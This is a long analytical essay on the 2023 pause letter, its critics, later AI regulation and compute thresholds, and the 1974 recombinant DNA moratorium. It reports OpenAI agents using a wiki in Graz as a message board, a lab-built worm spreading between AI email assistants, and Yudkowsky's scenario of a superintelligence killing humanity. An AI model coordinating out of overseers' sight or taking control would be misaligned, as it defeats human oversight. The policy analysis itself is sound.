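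Aaronson did not share Yudkowsky's views but thought they answered every question. On those views, AI differs from the printing press because it could become to humans what humans are to orangutans, and GPT-4 is terrifying because it is impressive. A six-month pause is far too short but better than nothing, and training can resume once researchers understand the systems well enough to explain mathematically why they will do nothing bad. These answers all follow from a definite belief about the harm, which many signatories did not hold.

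Bengio explained the letter's timing by saying that machines could now pass for human in conversation, an ability people could misuse for political ends. He probably would not have signed a year earlier, but progress had since sped up unexpectedly. This is a clear reason for alarm in 2023, but GPT-4 could already do what he described. In *The Open Letter Controversy*, Marcus still considered language models unreliable and not close to general intelligence, but thought they could do great damage because irresponsible companies were releasing them so widely and so fast. His view does not imply that a bigger model would be safer.

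Alexis Hunt, a commenter under Aaronson's post, answered all four questions without mentioning superintelligence. Hunt would pause any technology with known dangers until regulators were ready for them and the rules were in place, and preferred an 18-month pause to a six-month one. One could therefore coherently support a pause without accepting Yudkowsky's premises. But Hunt's worries included biased hiring software and unsettled copyright law, and Hunt did not think regulating the size of models made sense.

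Aaronson passed on a colleague's explanation for the pause's six-month length. Researchers had written papers on the safety of ChatGPT, but the release of GPT-4 made their work obsolete, and they feared GPT-5 would do the same. Aaronson joked that six months was just long enough to get papers into AI conferences. Still, the colleague's reason for a pause was better than any in the letter, because nobody can finish studying a model if its successor arrives within months.

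On the forum where Stein-Perlman had reposted the letter, a user named Greg Colbourn replied to the reader who had noticed that it did not explain why GPT-4 was a concern. Colbourn thought FLI could have explained this better and guessed that it had wanted the letter to appeal to many people. His own explanation was that OpenAI was already using GPT-4 to speed up the development of GPT-5, and that if GPT-5 could make GPT-6 on its own, the process might spiral into an unstoppable superintelligence.

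The evidence for this was OpenAI's report that it used GPT-4 internally for support, sales, content moderation and programming. A user called titotal did not consider that a sign of an impending intelligence explosion, and put the chance of GPT-5 making GPT-6 by itself at approximately 0 per cent. Within a day, the concrete claim had drawn a specific objection and a prediction that anyone could check later.

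### Too small a warning

Yudkowsky wrote in TIME on 29 March that he respected the people who had signed and thought a six-month moratorium was better than none. But he refused to sign because he thought FLI had understated the danger and asked for too little. He was worried about AI that becomes smarter than people, not AI that can compete with them.

In the scenario he described, a lab crosses a critical line, perhaps without noticing. Nobody knows how to make the resulting AI care about people, so it most likely does not, and it has other uses for the atoms in their bodies. It thinks millions of times faster than humans do. At first it exists only on computers, but it can email DNA sequences to laboratories that produce proteins on demand, and so build artificial life forms or molecular machinery. Everyone on Earth then dies, so humanity cannot learn from the mistake and try again.

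His request was just as explicit. He wanted governments to stop large training runs everywhere and indefinitely, with no exception for militaries. They would shut down the big clusters of chips that train AI, track every AI chip sold, and cap training compute, lowering the cap as algorithms improved. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the others should be willing to destroy it by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war. He estimated that making superhuman AI safe could easily take 30 years.

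Yudkowsky was much more specific than FLI about the harm he feared and the action he wanted. He describes the end of his scenario vividly, including the role of protein laboratories, but gives little argument for its starting premise, that an AI built with current methods would probably not care about people. He says many researchers expect the same. He also could not say which system would be the fatal one, because the thresholds "may not be obvious".

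Aaronson found too many gaps in a story that began with training GPT-5 and ended with the death of his children. He could imagine ways to fill them, but he could just as easily imagine GPT-5 saving the world from human stupidity, and he did not see why the first story was a thousand or a million times likelier. A commenter named Pat replied that Yudkowsky did not need such odds, since even a 50 per cent chance of doom would justify his plan. Pat was right that the plan did not require such odds, but a story with gaps gives no reason to put the chance at 50 per cent either.

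Yudkowsky was precise about what he was requesting, which led some readers to think he had proposed nuclear strikes on countries that would not join the agreement. He published two clarifications in the next two days. He had meant that the allies should bomb a dangerous data centre even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation, and he still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. He defended being so explicit by arguing that countries must make clear in advance what would lead them to use force. Both clarifications concern force and law, and neither explains the missing steps between training a model and human extinction.

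### Which systems, and who would enforce the pause

Other critics focused on what the letter asked for. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote Stochastic Parrots, told Reuters it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. GBH quoted James Grimmelmann, a Cornell law professor, who thought a pause was a good idea but called the letter vague and said it did not take "the regulatory problems seriously". In tweets reported by VentureBeat, Joanna Bryson of the Hertie School in Berlin complained that FLI had ignored the European Union's well-advanced AI legislation. She wanted safe products, which require regulation and audits, and saw no sense in an arbitrary slowdown.

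At an MIT event about two weeks after the letter came out, Altman said the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause" and that OpenAI was not training a successor to GPT-4 at the time, according to SiliconANGLE (2023). Business Insider reported that he agreed with parts of the letter and noted that OpenAI had spent more than six months working on GPT-4 between the end of training and its release.

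The underlying disagreement is about when to stop. FLI wanted labs to wait before training a model, while OpenAI trained first and tested afterwards. Testing before release may be enough if the danger comes from what customers do with the model, but it may come too late if the model can do harm inside the lab or if someone steals it. FLI could not win this argument without saying which danger it had in mind.

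Altman did not always insist on nuance. In May he signed a 22-word statement on extinction, which Fortune (2023) remarked had hardly more nuance than the pause letter. But the statement did not ask OpenAI to stop anything, so its drafters had less to explain.

Zvi replied to people who wanted more detail that petitions never set out long-term measures in full, and that those who sign only when every detail is settled will never coordinate. This is a fair reply to Grimmelmann, because FLI expected labs and policymakers to design the regulation later. It does not answer Mitchell's objection, because a lab that wanted to comply on the first day would have had to know which training runs to stop.

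Zvi also complained that FLI had combined propaganda and job losses with the loss of human control, although they require very different remedies. He was very confident that FLI had done this on purpose, since a pause would be a first step towards dealing with both, but he was guessing from outside. He thought the mixture also distorted the request. FLI wanted labs to develop powerful AI only once they were confident that its effects would be positive, and Zvi thought no technology with a wide impact on society could ever meet that standard. He would have asked for certainty that a new system could be contained and posed no existential risk. That standard is also very hard to meet, but a lab would at least know what it had to prove.

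A writer on the blog Planned Obsolescence favoured slowing down at once, but argued that the most important pause should come when the next model would be powerful enough to make humans obsolete. This ties the pause directly to the danger, though someone would still have to judge a model's abilities before training it.

### Signing an imperfect text

Marcus conceded many of the critics' points. He thought that the letter made too much of the arrival of artificial general intelligence, that nobody knew how to apply its main criterion, that there was no obvious way to ensure compliance, and that China might go ahead anyway. He "held [his] nose" and signed.

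He would have preferred his own plan. A month earlier, he and Michelle Rempel Garner, a Canadian member of parliament, had proposed a temporary ban on releasing such systems widely until governments had rules like those for medicines, with phased releases and evidence of safety. Research would continue during the ban. This plan addressed his fears better than FLI's did. GBH reported that he was less worried about machines beyond human control than about "mediocre AI" in wide use, including by criminals and terrorists. A pause in training would have left that AI on the market.

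By the time Marcus saw FLI's letter, the text was final and about 30 prominent people had signed. He wanted people who often disagreed, such as himself and Bengio, to speak up together, though he did not expect a moratorium. He thought no sane person could object to the letter's call for more accurate, safe and transparent systems.

The coalition Marcus hoped for did not form. He blamed critics who attacked the letter's sponsor, FLI, and asked people to judge the letter by its content. But the letter gave so little detail about how the harm would happen that readers had good reason to consider who wrote it. Marcus could read his own worries into the general wording. Gebru and colleagues knew FLI as a longtermist organisation, one that gives great weight to humanity's distant future, and interpreted the wording accordingly.

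### The dispute in late 2026

The critics' claim that "human-competitive intelligence" was imaginary has held up worst. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. In about a year, the best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, rose from 2 to 40.7 per cent, and the best score on OSWorld, which tests simple computer tasks, rose from 24.5 to 72.6 per cent. Models have since improved far beyond this and now compete with specialists in mathematics and programming. Narayanan and Kapoor had good reason in 2023 to doubt that exam results showed how useful a model was, but that doubt no longer supports the view that AI cannot compete with people at demanding work.

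High scores do not show that AI systems have minds, and companies are responsible for their products however capable they are. Bender has kept to her position. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes her in May 2026 describing the companies' alarms as part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", though by then there was plenty of evidence that AI systems were powerful.

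The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that most AI experts saw no scientific support for the idea that the whole human species was in imminent danger. Even so, people at the AI companies have come to support slowing down. That summer, CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development* reported that Altman and other AI leaders were in favour of pacing AI development. In September, Cawley (2026), in *No one is prepared for the consequences*, reported that OpenAI's chief scientist also thought development needed to slow down. People can support a slowdown without expecting extinction soon, as many of the letter's first signatories did.

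Gebru and colleagues were right to worry about synthetic media. Bloomberg (2026) reported in January that Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's AI company, was generating thousands of images of undressed people an hour. FLI's question about "propaganda and untruth" does not describe this harm. A limit on training models beyond GPT-4 would also have been poorly suited to preventing it, since software that undressed women in photographs was already on sale in 2019.

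Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions also held up well. In 2024 security researchers built the kind of worm the two had described, and it spread between AI email assistants in a laboratory. That same year Narayanan and Kapoor examined 78 election deepfakes and found that about half were not meant to deceive, and that the rest would have been cheap to make without AI. However, they were checking their own prediction, and elections are not the only target for propaganda. They were half right about secrecy. The leading American labs still keep their strongest models closed, but Meta and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek have released models much better than the 2023 LLaMA, which bears out Narayanan and Kapoor's view that containment would be difficult.

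They did not foresee how much the security danger would grow with the models' abilities. Epoch AI found that the median forecaster had underestimated the 2025 results on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, by 20 percentage points. More capable models can be better at hacking, which is a specific reason to worry about systems more powerful than GPT-4. FLI could have given that reason in 2023, but the letter does not mention hacking.

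The prediction titotal made on the forum held. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and it did not make GPT-6 on its own. Humanity also survived GPT-5, but this does not refute Yudkowsky, whose prediction was about AI smarter than humans, not a particular model or year. He expected governments to reject his policy, and so far they have.

The letter's largest fears have not come true. Companies have not automated all the jobs, and nonhuman minds have not replaced humanity or taken control of civilization. FLI gave no dates, so its long-term warning could still prove right. But the labs did not pause, and went on to train many models more powerful than GPT-4. Anyone who thought the letter meant that the very next models would bring these outcomes was wrong, though FLI did not make clear in the letter whether it meant that.

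## What governments did after the pause letter

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused to pause, but none did. Two months after the letter there had been "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown", according to the institute's *FLI on a Statement on AI Risk and Next Steps* (2023). By the end of 2023, however, the European Union had agreed on rules for the most powerful AI models, the US president had ordered companies to report on theirs, and Britain had hosted a summit about them.

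The pause letter came before all of these government actions, but so did ChatGPT, which could also have prompted them. In a few cases, officials named the letter when they explained their actions. In others, the timing or the people involved make an effect plausible. In the rest, the only connection is that the letter came first.

### The letter from twelve members of the European Parliament

The best-documented response is *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament*, an open letter of 17 April 2023. Its twelve signatories were all members of the Parliament working on the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, including its two lead negotiators, Dragoş Tudorache and Brando Benifei. They shared some of the concerns in FLI's letter but disagreed with "some of its more alarmist statements". They agreed with what they called its core message, that powerful AI was developing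 fast and needed "significant political attention".

FLI had mainly asked for a pause, which the twelve MEPs neither supported nor rejected. They also did not say which statements they found alarmist. FLI's four questions covered dangers ranging from propaganda to nonhuman minds replacing humanity, so the MEPs could reject some of them, accept others and still agree with the letter. If FLI had built its case on one clearly described danger, the MEPs would have found it harder to agree with the letter without taking a position on that danger.

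Some news reports made the MEPs sound firmer than they were. Inquirer News' *EU lawmakers call for summit to control ‘very powerful’ AI* (2023), a Reuters story, quoted them as wanting "political action", a bigger commitment than attention. TNW quoted them as calling FLI's statements "unnecessarily alarmist", but that phrase does not appear in their letter.

The MEPs promised to add rules to the AI Act for foundation models, large models such as GPT-4 that companies can adapt to many purposes. They asked European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and US President Joe Biden to convene a summit on governing very powerful AI. They also asked companies to be more open with regulators and to keep control of the systems they were building.

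The MEPs wrote that public access to powerful AI, and its rapid improvement over the previous year, had "prompted us to pause and reflect on our work". They mentioned FLI's pause letter only after that, and did not call it the cause. The idea of regulating such models was also older than the letter. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021 as a law about risky uses of AI, and in December 2022 the member states' governments agreed that it should cover general-purpose AI too. The pause letter may have made the MEPs more determined, or given them a good occasion to announce something they already wanted.

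Tegmark was delighted with their reply. "They can think whatever they want as long as they do the right thing," he told Reuters. He said a key goal of the letter had been to "mainstream the conversation about policymaking and regulation". Because he said this only three weeks after the letter came out, when a pause was still possible, it supports his September account of what he had wanted.

### What became of the promise

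In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for a version of the AI Act that included requirements for foundation models. France, Germany and Italy then argued for relying on codes of conduct for these models instead. In December the negotiators agreed on binding requirements for the models, which they now called general-purpose AI models.

Every provider of a general-purpose AI model must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 51* sets the compute threshold for systemic risk at 10^25 operations. Regulators presume that a model above the threshold has the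 "high impact capabilities" that put it in this group. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, and it must amend the threshold when technical progress requires it.

The scope of these duties is defined much more exactly than the harm. *Article 55*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, reproduces a definition of systemic risk that includes foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". That is hardly more specific than FLI's "profound risks to society and humanity". A voluntary code of practice, finished in July 2025, added detail. Companies that follow its safety chapter have to assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Companies therefore now examine and report on loss of control, the subject of one of FLI's four questions.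 But the MEPs' letter of April 2023 does not mention compute or any of these four risks, so a link between them and the pause letter is plausible at most.

The duties have applied to new models since August 2025. On 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce them, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. Providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment, postponed the main rules on high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not delay the duties for general-purpose models, so these duties, which legislators added late, are in force before much of the original law.

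The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, reported that they went to more than 30 providers, most of which had not been in informal contact with the office. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman was asked about OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. He said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Six days earlier, OpenAI had confirmed that some of its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. It also filed an incident report with the Commission.

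It is too early to know how firmly the Commission will use these powers. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, put the AI Office's safety team at 38 people, and Meta has not signed the code. A recall would also come after a model's release, whereas FLI wanted to stop the next models before anyone trained them.

### An old framework and an old law

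UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, responded faster than the MEPs. On 30 March 2023 it called on countries to implement its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which in its view already provided all the necessary safeguards. Fox News presented the call as following the pause letter, and the timing makes a link plausible. UNESCO's members had endorsed the Recommendation in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release, so the agency was using the attention to ask for something it had long wanted.

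On the same day, the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), the campaign group that some people confused with FLI, filed its complaint with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). *In the Matter of OpenAI* (2023) quoted the pause letter and called its demand "precisely the focus of this Complaint". However, it misdescribed that demand as a call to suspend further deployment of models such as GPT-4, when FLI had asked only for a pause in training.

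The letter was probably a late addition to the complaint. CAIDP's screenshot of OpenAI's website is dated 25 March, three days before the pause letter became public, and *OpenAI's ChatGPT faces U.S. FTC complaint* (Meyer, 2023) describes a coordinated effort by civil society groups in the United States and Europe. CAIDP's president, Marc Rotenberg, was an early signatory and may have seen FLI's text in advance, but most of the complaint has nothing to do with the letter.

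The complaint is much more specific than the pause letter, partly because it had to identify "unfair or deceptive" business practices, which the FTC can act against. CAIDP conceded that existential risk was outside the agency's authority. It mentioned Russell's warnings about losing control, but based its case on smaller and better documented harms. OpenAI had shown some users' chat histories to other users, refused to say how it trained GPT-4, and released the model after finding that it could reproduce demeaning stereotypes. CAIDP took that finding from the GPT-4 system card. A regulator could have done little with FLI's four questions, since none describes a practice that breaks a law.

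In July 2023, news outlets reported that the FTC was investigating OpenAI over data security and false statements about people. CAIDP's complaint may well have contributed to the investigation. Any contribution from the pause letter was indirect. The investigation did not stop OpenAI from releasing new models.

### Hearings in Washington and a summit in Britain

On 16 May 2023 Altman and Marcus testified before a US Senate subcommittee, and senators asked about the proposed six-month pause. Altman replied that the letter had framed the issue wrongly. He thought what mattered was audits and safety standards, and asked what anyone would do when the pause ended. He proposed an agency to license models above a certain level of capability. The subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, wanted safeguards but opposed a pause because he expected foreign rivals to keep going.

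In July the same subcommittee heard Bengio and Russell, both of whom FLI had consulted on the draft letter. The letter may have helped to bring them there, but the senators had other reasons to invite them. Bengio had won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Russell had co-written the standard textbook on AI. Blumenthal and a Republican colleague, Josh Hawley, later outlined a licensing system, but Congress did not enact it.

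The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) listed the hearings, emergency White House meetings and a stronger EU draft as events since the letter, without claiming that the letter had caused them. It did claim that the letter "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk". Marcus was less satisfied, saying in the same press release, "No new laws have passed."

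On 30 October 2023, Biden signed an executive order on AI. It required any company training a model with more than 10^26 operations to tell the government about the training, its security measures and the results of its safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological data, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. Officials set this lower threshold with a specific danger in mind. They feared that a small model trained on genetic sequences, though not powerful in general, might help someone design a pathogen.

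The order did not cite the pause letter, and the letter's influence on it is uncertain. Biden also had other influences. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that the president had found plenty more to worry about after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as the villain. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. California put the 10^26 figure into its own law later that year.

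Britain changed course more visibly. On 29 March 2023, as news of the pause letter was spreading, the government published a policy paper that proposed no new AI regulator and no immediate legislation. By June the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had announced a summit on AI safety. At the summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration. They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as particular concerns.

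In response to the pause letter, the MEPs had asked von der Leyen and Biden to call a summit, but neither did. Sunak decided to hold one after he had met the heads of the leading labs and after the one-sentence extinction statement of May. The pause letter plausibly influenced his decision too, but nobody can separate its effect from those of the meeting and the statement. The summit's declaration set no limit on training.

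### "More powerful than GPT-4" as a number

The thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 can be used to work out what FLI's undefined phrase would have meant in law. A model's training compute is the number of chips, multiplied by the operations each one actually performs per second and by the training time in seconds. The forum estimate of about 3 × 10^25 for GPT-4 assumed that the chips ran at half their maximum speed. At a third of maximum speed, the estimate falls to about 2 × 10^25. Epoch AI also worked from the hardware and training time and got 2.1 × 10^25, which it labels a low-precision estimate.

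If training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 operations, a law against training anything more powerful would have forbidden runs above that number. The EU's threshold is less than half that number, so GPT-4 itself would exceed it. The American threshold is almost five times GPT-4's compute, so a company could have used four times as much compute as GPT-4 without having to report anything under the American rule.

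The table applies the three lines to some of the models whose compute Epoch AI has estimated.

| Model | Estimated operations | More than GPT-4? | Above the EU's 10^25? | Above the US 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 1.1 × 10^25 | No | Yes | No |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.6 × 10^25 | No | Yes | No |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | – | Yes | No |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

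Claude 3 Opus shows a weakness of measuring a model's power by its training compute. Anthropic reported on its release in 2024 that it beat GPT-4 on most common tests, yet it is estimated to have used less compute. A ban set at GPT-4's compute would therefore not have covered it. The estimate is rough, though. Epoch AI inferred it from test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so the true figure could easily be higher than GPT-4's.

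The American threshold had little time to take effect. The first model to exceed 10^26 operations in Epoch AI's data was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, the month after Trump revoked the order. Companies had to report while still planning or training such a model, so the rule may have applied to Grok-3 before its release. Musk, who owns xAI, had signed the pause letter.

A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated. By December 2025, the largest data centre could do more than 20 training runs of GPT-4's size every month, or about one every day and a half, according to Lee (2025, *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*). FLI did not have to solve this problem for a six-month pause, but legislators writing a permanent rule had to, which is why the Commission can change the EU's threshold.

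### Why attention did not bring a pause

The political scientist John Kingdon studied why governments take up some issues and not others. His book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) drew on 247 interviews with people involved in American health and transport policy. He concluded that problems and solutions reach politicians by different routes. A disaster or a striking report can make a problem urgent within days. Solutions take years, because specialists have to circulate proposals, discard the impractical ones and get colleagues used to the rest. When politicians suddenly want to act, during what Kingdon called a policy window, they mostly choose from the proposals that are ready.

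He gave the example of federal money for urban public transport. Its supporters first presented it as a cure for traffic congestion, then for air pollution, and later for energy shortages. They kept the same solution and attached it to whichever problem worried people at the time.

On this account, a warning can persuade officials that a problem is urgent without influencing the remedy they choose. FLI's remedy was at a disadvantage because hardly anyone in government had considered it, FLI had given no way to verify it, and it would have cost powerful companies a great deal. In contrast, UNESCO had a finished text, CAIDP had a consumer protection law, and the MEPs had a pending bill they could add to.

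FLI soon offered governments a more detailed set of proposals. The Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), a 14-page brief dated 12 April, supplied much of what the letter lacked. It described AI-generated voices in financial scams, credit scoring that discriminates against ethnic groups, and cheap chemical, biological and cyber weapons for groups outside government control. It then made seven recommendations, several of them precise enough to debate:

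- Developers of powerful models would need certification from independent auditors before release, after tests for dangers such as weaponisation.
- Companies would have to complete a risk assessment before they could use large amounts of computing power, and chips would alert regulators to unauthorised training runs.
- Developers of general-purpose AI would be strictly liable for harm, meaning that a victim would not have to prove negligence.
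- If governments set up national AI laboratories, at least a quarter of the resources would go to technical safety projects.

The brief still gave little detail on the largest danger. FLI wrote that AI systems might pursue goals in ways that place "negligible value" on human existence, but did not explain how this would lead to extinction. It also set no compute threshold, and recommended instead that national agencies define which systems to oversee. Yet two weeks after the letter, FLI had enough information to put a number on "more powerful than GPT-4". The brief included an estimate that GPT-4 had used 7,000 per cent more compute than GPT-3, or 71 times as much. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10^23 operations, which puts GPT-4 at about 2.2 × 10^25.

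FLI acknowledged that the recommendations in its brief largely reflected a consensus among AI policy experts. Its auditing scheme could build on checks in the EU's draft AI Act, its model for a national agency was a 2021 proposal by the economist Anton Korinek, and its rule that chatbots must identify themselves came partly from UNESCO's work. This overlap makes FLI's influence hard to detect. The brief appeared five days before the MEPs' letter, but the MEPs did not cite it. The brief also resembles parts of the final AI Act, but partly because FLI had borrowed from the draft.

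Kingdon's account is loose enough to fit many outcomes after the fact, and he developed it in Washington, not Brussels. But it could have been proved wrong here if governments had adopted measures that nobody had proposed before the letter. Compute thresholds come closest to being such a measure, since they were unfamiliar to most politicians in early 2023, but specialists already knew the idea. Korinek had suggested that an agency might select systems by their compute, and FLI's brief cited a detailed 2022 plan for monitoring compute that Anthropic staff had helped write. The pause was the newer idea, and no government adopted it.

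### ChatGPT, Italy and Geoffrey Hinton

ChatGPT probably accounts for more of the political response than the letter does. OpenAI released it in November 2022, and within about two months analysts estimated that it had 100 million users. Officials could try it themselves, and the MEPs said that public access to such systems had made them reconsider their work. In the second week of April, China's internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI, and the Biden administration asked for public comments on how to hold AI systems accountable. Both governments had probably started this work before FLI published its letter two weeks earlier.

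Italy acted sooner still. On 31 March its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country for about four weeks. TNW reported that France and Spain had also opened investigations. The Italian order came three days after the pause letter, but the authority based it on a data leak of 20 March, the lack of a legal basis for collecting people's data and the absence of age checks. Because it could point to particular breaches of an existing law, the authority could get a product withdrawn without showing that AI threatened civilization.

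Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies systems like GPT-4, announced on 1 May that he had left Google so he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He had not signed the pause letter because he did not want to criticise companies publicly while he worked for one. His departure came too late to influence the MEPs, but before the Senate hearings, the executive order and the British summit. The extinction statement followed at the end of May.

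The pause letter's effect is therefore easiest to see in April. Even then, the MEPs were working on a law that governments had already agreed to extend to general-purpose AI, and the EU would probably have regulated models like GPT-4 without the letter. The letter more plausibly contributed to Britain's change of course, because the British government had no comparable plan under way in March. But Hinton, the labs' leaders and the signatories of the extinction statement may also have contributed to that change.

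## Three earlier letters: recombinant DNA in 1974, AI research and autonomous weapons in 2015

No government halted AI training after the pause letter, but biologists had once halted some of their own research after an open letter. FLI cited this as a precedent in its 2023 FAQ. In July 1974, eleven American scientists asked colleagues around the world to put off certain genetic experiments. Their colleagues complied, and seven months later a conference at Asilomar in California replaced most of the halt with safety rules. The 2017 Asilomar AI Principles, which the pause letter quotes, are named after the same conference centre.

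FLI had also published two letters about AI in 2015. In January it asked for more research and summed up the danger in one word, "pitfalls". In July it asked for a ban on a class of autonomous weapons and explained how they would do harm.

### One student's experiment

The 1974 letter was about recombinant DNA, which researchers make by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. Three years earlier, Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, had planned to put genes from the tumour virus SV40 into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) reports that she mentioned the plan at a summer course taught by Robert Pollack. Pollack feared that a cancer-causing gene could spread through the human population, and he contacted Berg to insist that the work stop. Berg saw no real danger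 at first, but he and Mertz gave up the experiment.

In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, found a much easier way to copy recombinant DNA in bacteria. When Boyer described it at a conference that June, the scientists there voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards. The academy set up a committee and put Berg in charge.

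### What Berg's committee asked for

In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. Both involved plasmids, small pieces of DNA that bacteria copy separately from their main DNA and can pass to one another.

- **Type 1:** making new plasmids that could give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to produce toxins, that they did not already have. This type also covered new combinations of resistance to medically useful antibiotics, unless plasmids with the same combination already existed in nature.
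- **Type 2:** joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

The 1974 letter described the path to harm in only a few sentences. Researchers used *E. coli* to copy recombinant DNA. Related strains live in people's intestines and swap genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. New DNA could therefore escape from a laboratory and spread among people, animals and plants. If it came from a tumour virus, more people might get cancer.

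The committee was more lenient about experiments that joined ordinary animal DNA to plasmids. Scientists could go ahead, but the committee asked them to weigh their plans carefully, because many animal cells contain sequences also found in tumour viruses. It also asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to consider setting up a group to test the hazards and write guidelines, and it called for an international meeting early the next year.

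The 1974 halt had no fixed length and was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the recombinant DNA from spreading. "Better" is a loose standard, but readers knew what kind of progress would end the halt, and roughly when scientists would meet to discuss it. Aaronson complained in 2023 that the pause letter gave no way of knowing when it would be safe to resume.

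Berg's committee did all this without claiming to know that the experiments were dangerous. It wrote that its concern was based on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk". Grace (2015) studied the episode in *The Asilomar Conference*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation. She found that scientists at the time often called the concerns speculative and complained about the lack of evidence. She did not think the risks of recombinant DNA were obviously simpler to evaluate than those of AI.

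The 1974 letter weakens the argument that FLI had to be vague because nobody knew what the next models would do. Berg and his colleagues did not know what their organisms would do either, but they still described the danger they had in mind. Their task was easier in one way, because biologists choose which genes to put into a bacterium and the committee could list the ones it feared. An AI lab cannot choose a model's abilities this way before training, so FLI could not have written an equivalent list, but it could still have described how a model might cause harm.

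### Why scientists complied

Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, wrote that the request had dismayed many scientists, but that the moratorium was "universally observed". The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* uses the same phrase. Berg was not a neutral source, because he had organised the halt, and nobody inspected laboratories to check compliance.

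His claim is still plausible. Biologists knew which DNA they were joining, so they could tell at once whether the request applied to them. Colleagues could often tell too, because a published paper has to describe its methods. By contrast, a lab that read the pause letter could not be sure which of its training runs counted as "more powerful than GPT-4".

The field was also small. Boyer's laboratory was a major source of the enzyme that researchers used to cut DNA. The sociologist Sheldon Krimsky, whom Grace quotes, thought the list of signatories "reads like a Who's Who in molecular biology". Cohen and Boyer both signed, so the two scientists best placed to do the experiments had promised not to do them. Time's *Doomsday* found only one earlier attempt at such self-policing, in 1939, when a few physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that Germany might use.

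### From a halt to graded rules

About 150 scientists from around the world met at Asilomar in February 1975 to decide whether to resume the paused experiments. They still had very little evidence about the hazards. In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) admitted that evaluating the hazards had proved "extremely difficult".

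The participants made more progress on preventing the DNA from spreading. They realised they could breed bacteria and plasmids that would barely survive outside a laboratory, and expected this to make the experiments safer by "many orders of magnitude". They therefore agreed that most of the work could resume if the containment matched the estimated risk. They set out four levels of containment, each adding precautions to the one before.

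| Level | Examples of experiments | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Lab coats, no food or drink, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from species that do not normally exchange genes, if the result is unlikely to be more harmful | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that produces airborne droplets |
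| Moderate | Copying DNA from animal viruses or warm-blooded animals in bacteria | Gloves, air pressure that keeps germs in, bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | Making organisms that could cause severe disease or ecological damage | Air locks, showers on leaving, treated exhaust air, bacteria tested to show that they stay confined |

The participants ruled out copying DNA from highly dangerous germs, copying DNA that contained toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria whose recombinant DNA could make something harmful. Like the compute thresholds in later AI law, the ten-litre limit was a crude measure of danger, but a laboratory could check it for itself.

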